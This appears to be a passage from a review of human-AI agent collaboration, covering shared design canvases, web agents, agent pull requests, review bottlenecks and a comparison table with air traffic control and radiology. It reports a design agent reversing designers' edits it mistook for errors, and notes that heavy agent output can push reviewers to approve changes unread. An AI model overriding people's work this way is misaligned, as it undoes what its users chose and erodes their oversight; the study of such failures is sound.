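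Shao and colleagues also tested whether working at the same time was better than taking turns. Professional travel planners and data analysts used the same agent both ways, and 70% of comparisons in each group favoured working without turns. Satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95 out of 5 for travel planning and from 3.55 to 4.25 for data analysis. Quality scores rose by only 0.03 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. People clearly liked not having to wait, but the evidence that it improved their work is much weaker.

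The users still left much of the direct work to the agent. Between 21% and 32% of their actions were changes or searches in the workspace, and the rest were mainly messages. The share of workspace actions was highest for research writing, where users often had strong opinions about how to organise the papers. Poor communication was the most common problem, occurring in 65% of sessions. For example, some agents didn't tell their partner when they had finished, and others ignored earlier messages and asked the same question again.

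#### When the agent undoes your edit

When a person and a machine work on the same object at the same time, one can undo the other's work, which doesn't happen when they read separate X-rays. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, had ten professional designers share a drawing canvas with an agent. The agent could detect that the canvas had changed but couldn't tell its own changes from the designer's. It sometimes treated a designer's edit as an error and reversed it, and designers who experienced this stopped intervening.

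The researchers then built Cleo, an agent that handles edits in three steps:

1. It records separately what the designer and the agent have changed.
2. It works out whether the designer's edit is a correction to the agent's task or independent work.
3. It changes its plan only if the edit conflicts with the plan or points in a new direction.

Twelve designers used Cleo for a total of 255 requests. During 34% of the requests, they worked on the canvas alongside the agent or used its unfinished work. They watched the agent during 70% and left it entirely alone for at least part of 69%. These figures overlap because one request could include several kinds of behaviour. Some designers completed a task the agent hadn't reached yet. Others copied its unfinished design and developed the copy separately, which avoided clashes but left two versions to compare.

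The designers often changed how they divided the work because of something they saw. They noticed a drop in quality during 15% of requests and a misunderstanding during 11%. Designers who didn't yet know what Cleo could do often watched it from start to finish. As with controllers and SAINTEX, working in parallel saved little attention until people knew which parts they could safely ignore. Son and colleagues didn't compare the finished designs with designs made alone, so their study shows how people share this kind of work but not whether sharing it leads to better designs.

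Older software for groups offers simpler protection. Palanque lists locks, which stop two users changing the same item at once, and collaborative undo. A lock makes one side wait, while undo lets both continue, provided it can remove the agent's changes without removing the person's. Neither helps after an agent has sent an email or paid for a hotel.

When several people work in the same document, they also have to decide who owns each agent. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025), teams could see the tasks that their colleagues had given to agents. They treated each agent's profile as belonging to its creator, but shared the agents themselves and the text the agents produced. A colleague might therefore edit an agent's paragraph but hesitate to change the instructions that led to it.

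When a person and an agent share a browser, they often take turns rather than work in parallel. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) recorded who took each step as 20 people completed web tasks with an agent called CowPilot. The person could pause the agent, reject its next step or take a different one. Shao and colleagues classify this as turn-taking because the person and the agent acted on the same page in sequence.

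### Code: separate copies, one reviewer

Programmers usually avoid clashing edits by working on separate copies of the code. A person or an agent then submits a pull request, a set of changes for someone to review before they enter the shared version. This lets many agents work at once, but it only delays some conflicts until the copies are merged.

*AgenticFlict* (2026) found that larger pull requests from agents were more likely to conflict with other changes, and that conflict rates differed between agents. A simple calculation shows why size matters. Suppose a project has 100 files and a developer changes five of them. If an agent changes five files at random, there is a 23% chance that both change at least one of the same files. If the agent changes 20, the chance is 68%. Changes to the same file don't always conflict, and real edits aren't random, but smaller tasks still make conflicts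 less likely.

Git, the usual program for combining copies, flags a conflict when two people have changed the same lines, but it can't detect every incompatible change. If an agent changes a function to return metres and a developer adds code elsewhere that expects feet, Git may merge the text without a conflict and the program may still fail. Dividing the files is therefore like dividing flights by their current altitude without checking which of them will have to climb.

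The existing tools for preventing conflicts may also be too slow. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) points out that earlier methods assume people's working hours and typing speed. An agent can make a large change before a developer notices that it has started.

Review makes much of this work serial again. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) found that a single person handled all the human work on 88.7% of agents' pull requests. Suppose four agents each finish a change every 20 minutes, and one developer needs 10 minutes to review each change. The agents produce 12 changes an hour, but the developer can review only 6. Adding agents only lengthens the queue, which gives the developer more reason to approve changes without reading them carefully.

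### Is the pair better than either alone?

On some programming tasks, people and AI do much better together than either does alone. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 people with five language models. The models alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and people with AI solved 31.11%. The researchers had designed the tasks to be too hard for either side alone, so the result shows that joint work can help when both have something to contribute, but it doesn't show how often programmers meet such tasks.

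When an agent can do nearly all of a task, the benefit comes mostly from handing the work over. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), people reproduced the computed results of research papers with and without an agent, and took 2.11 times as long without it. In 19 of the 25 joint sessions, the agent needed no help after the person had started it, so the person's presence mattered only in the other six.

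Working alone, the agent also fully or partly resolved all but two of the 114 obstacles it met, while people left 11 of 60 unresolved. People may still be useful for deciding whether the reproduced result is the right one, but they don't need to watch every step to do that.

Agents have done less well in open competition. In *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), three agents working alone came 9th, 10th and 11th among 29 teams in a data science contest. Newer agents might rank higher, and people would then delegate more of the work they now do with agents in joint sessions.

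The table compares these fields with air traffic control.

| Field | How separable are the cases? | How quickly do errors show? | Can people undo an action? | What does the evidence support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic | Partly, since nearby flights interact | Usually within minutes | They can change a clearance in time, but not reverse a collision | Sharing works in simulators, but its effect on workload is uncertain |
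| Chest X-rays | Almost completely between patients | After weeks or years, if at all | They can correct a report, but not recover lost time for treatment | AI can identify some normal X-rays with few serious misses; practice needs careful auditing |
| Mammography | Almost completely between patients | Sometimes only at the next screening or later | They can recall a woman, but not recover lost time | Strong support for sorting scans if a person reads each one; less for AI alone |
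| Cockpit tasks | Hardly, since all affect one aircraft | Often within seconds or minutes | Often, if there is enough time and height | Only early support for displays that assign tasks |
| Documents and designs | Partly, if each side edits different parts | Often at once, if someone is looking | Usually, unless the agent has acted outside the file | People prefer not taking turns; better quality is less certain |
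| Software | Partly, since separate copies must later fit together | When the copies combine, during tests or after release | Usually before release, less reliably afterwards | Joint work helps on some tasks, but one person's review can become the bottleneck |
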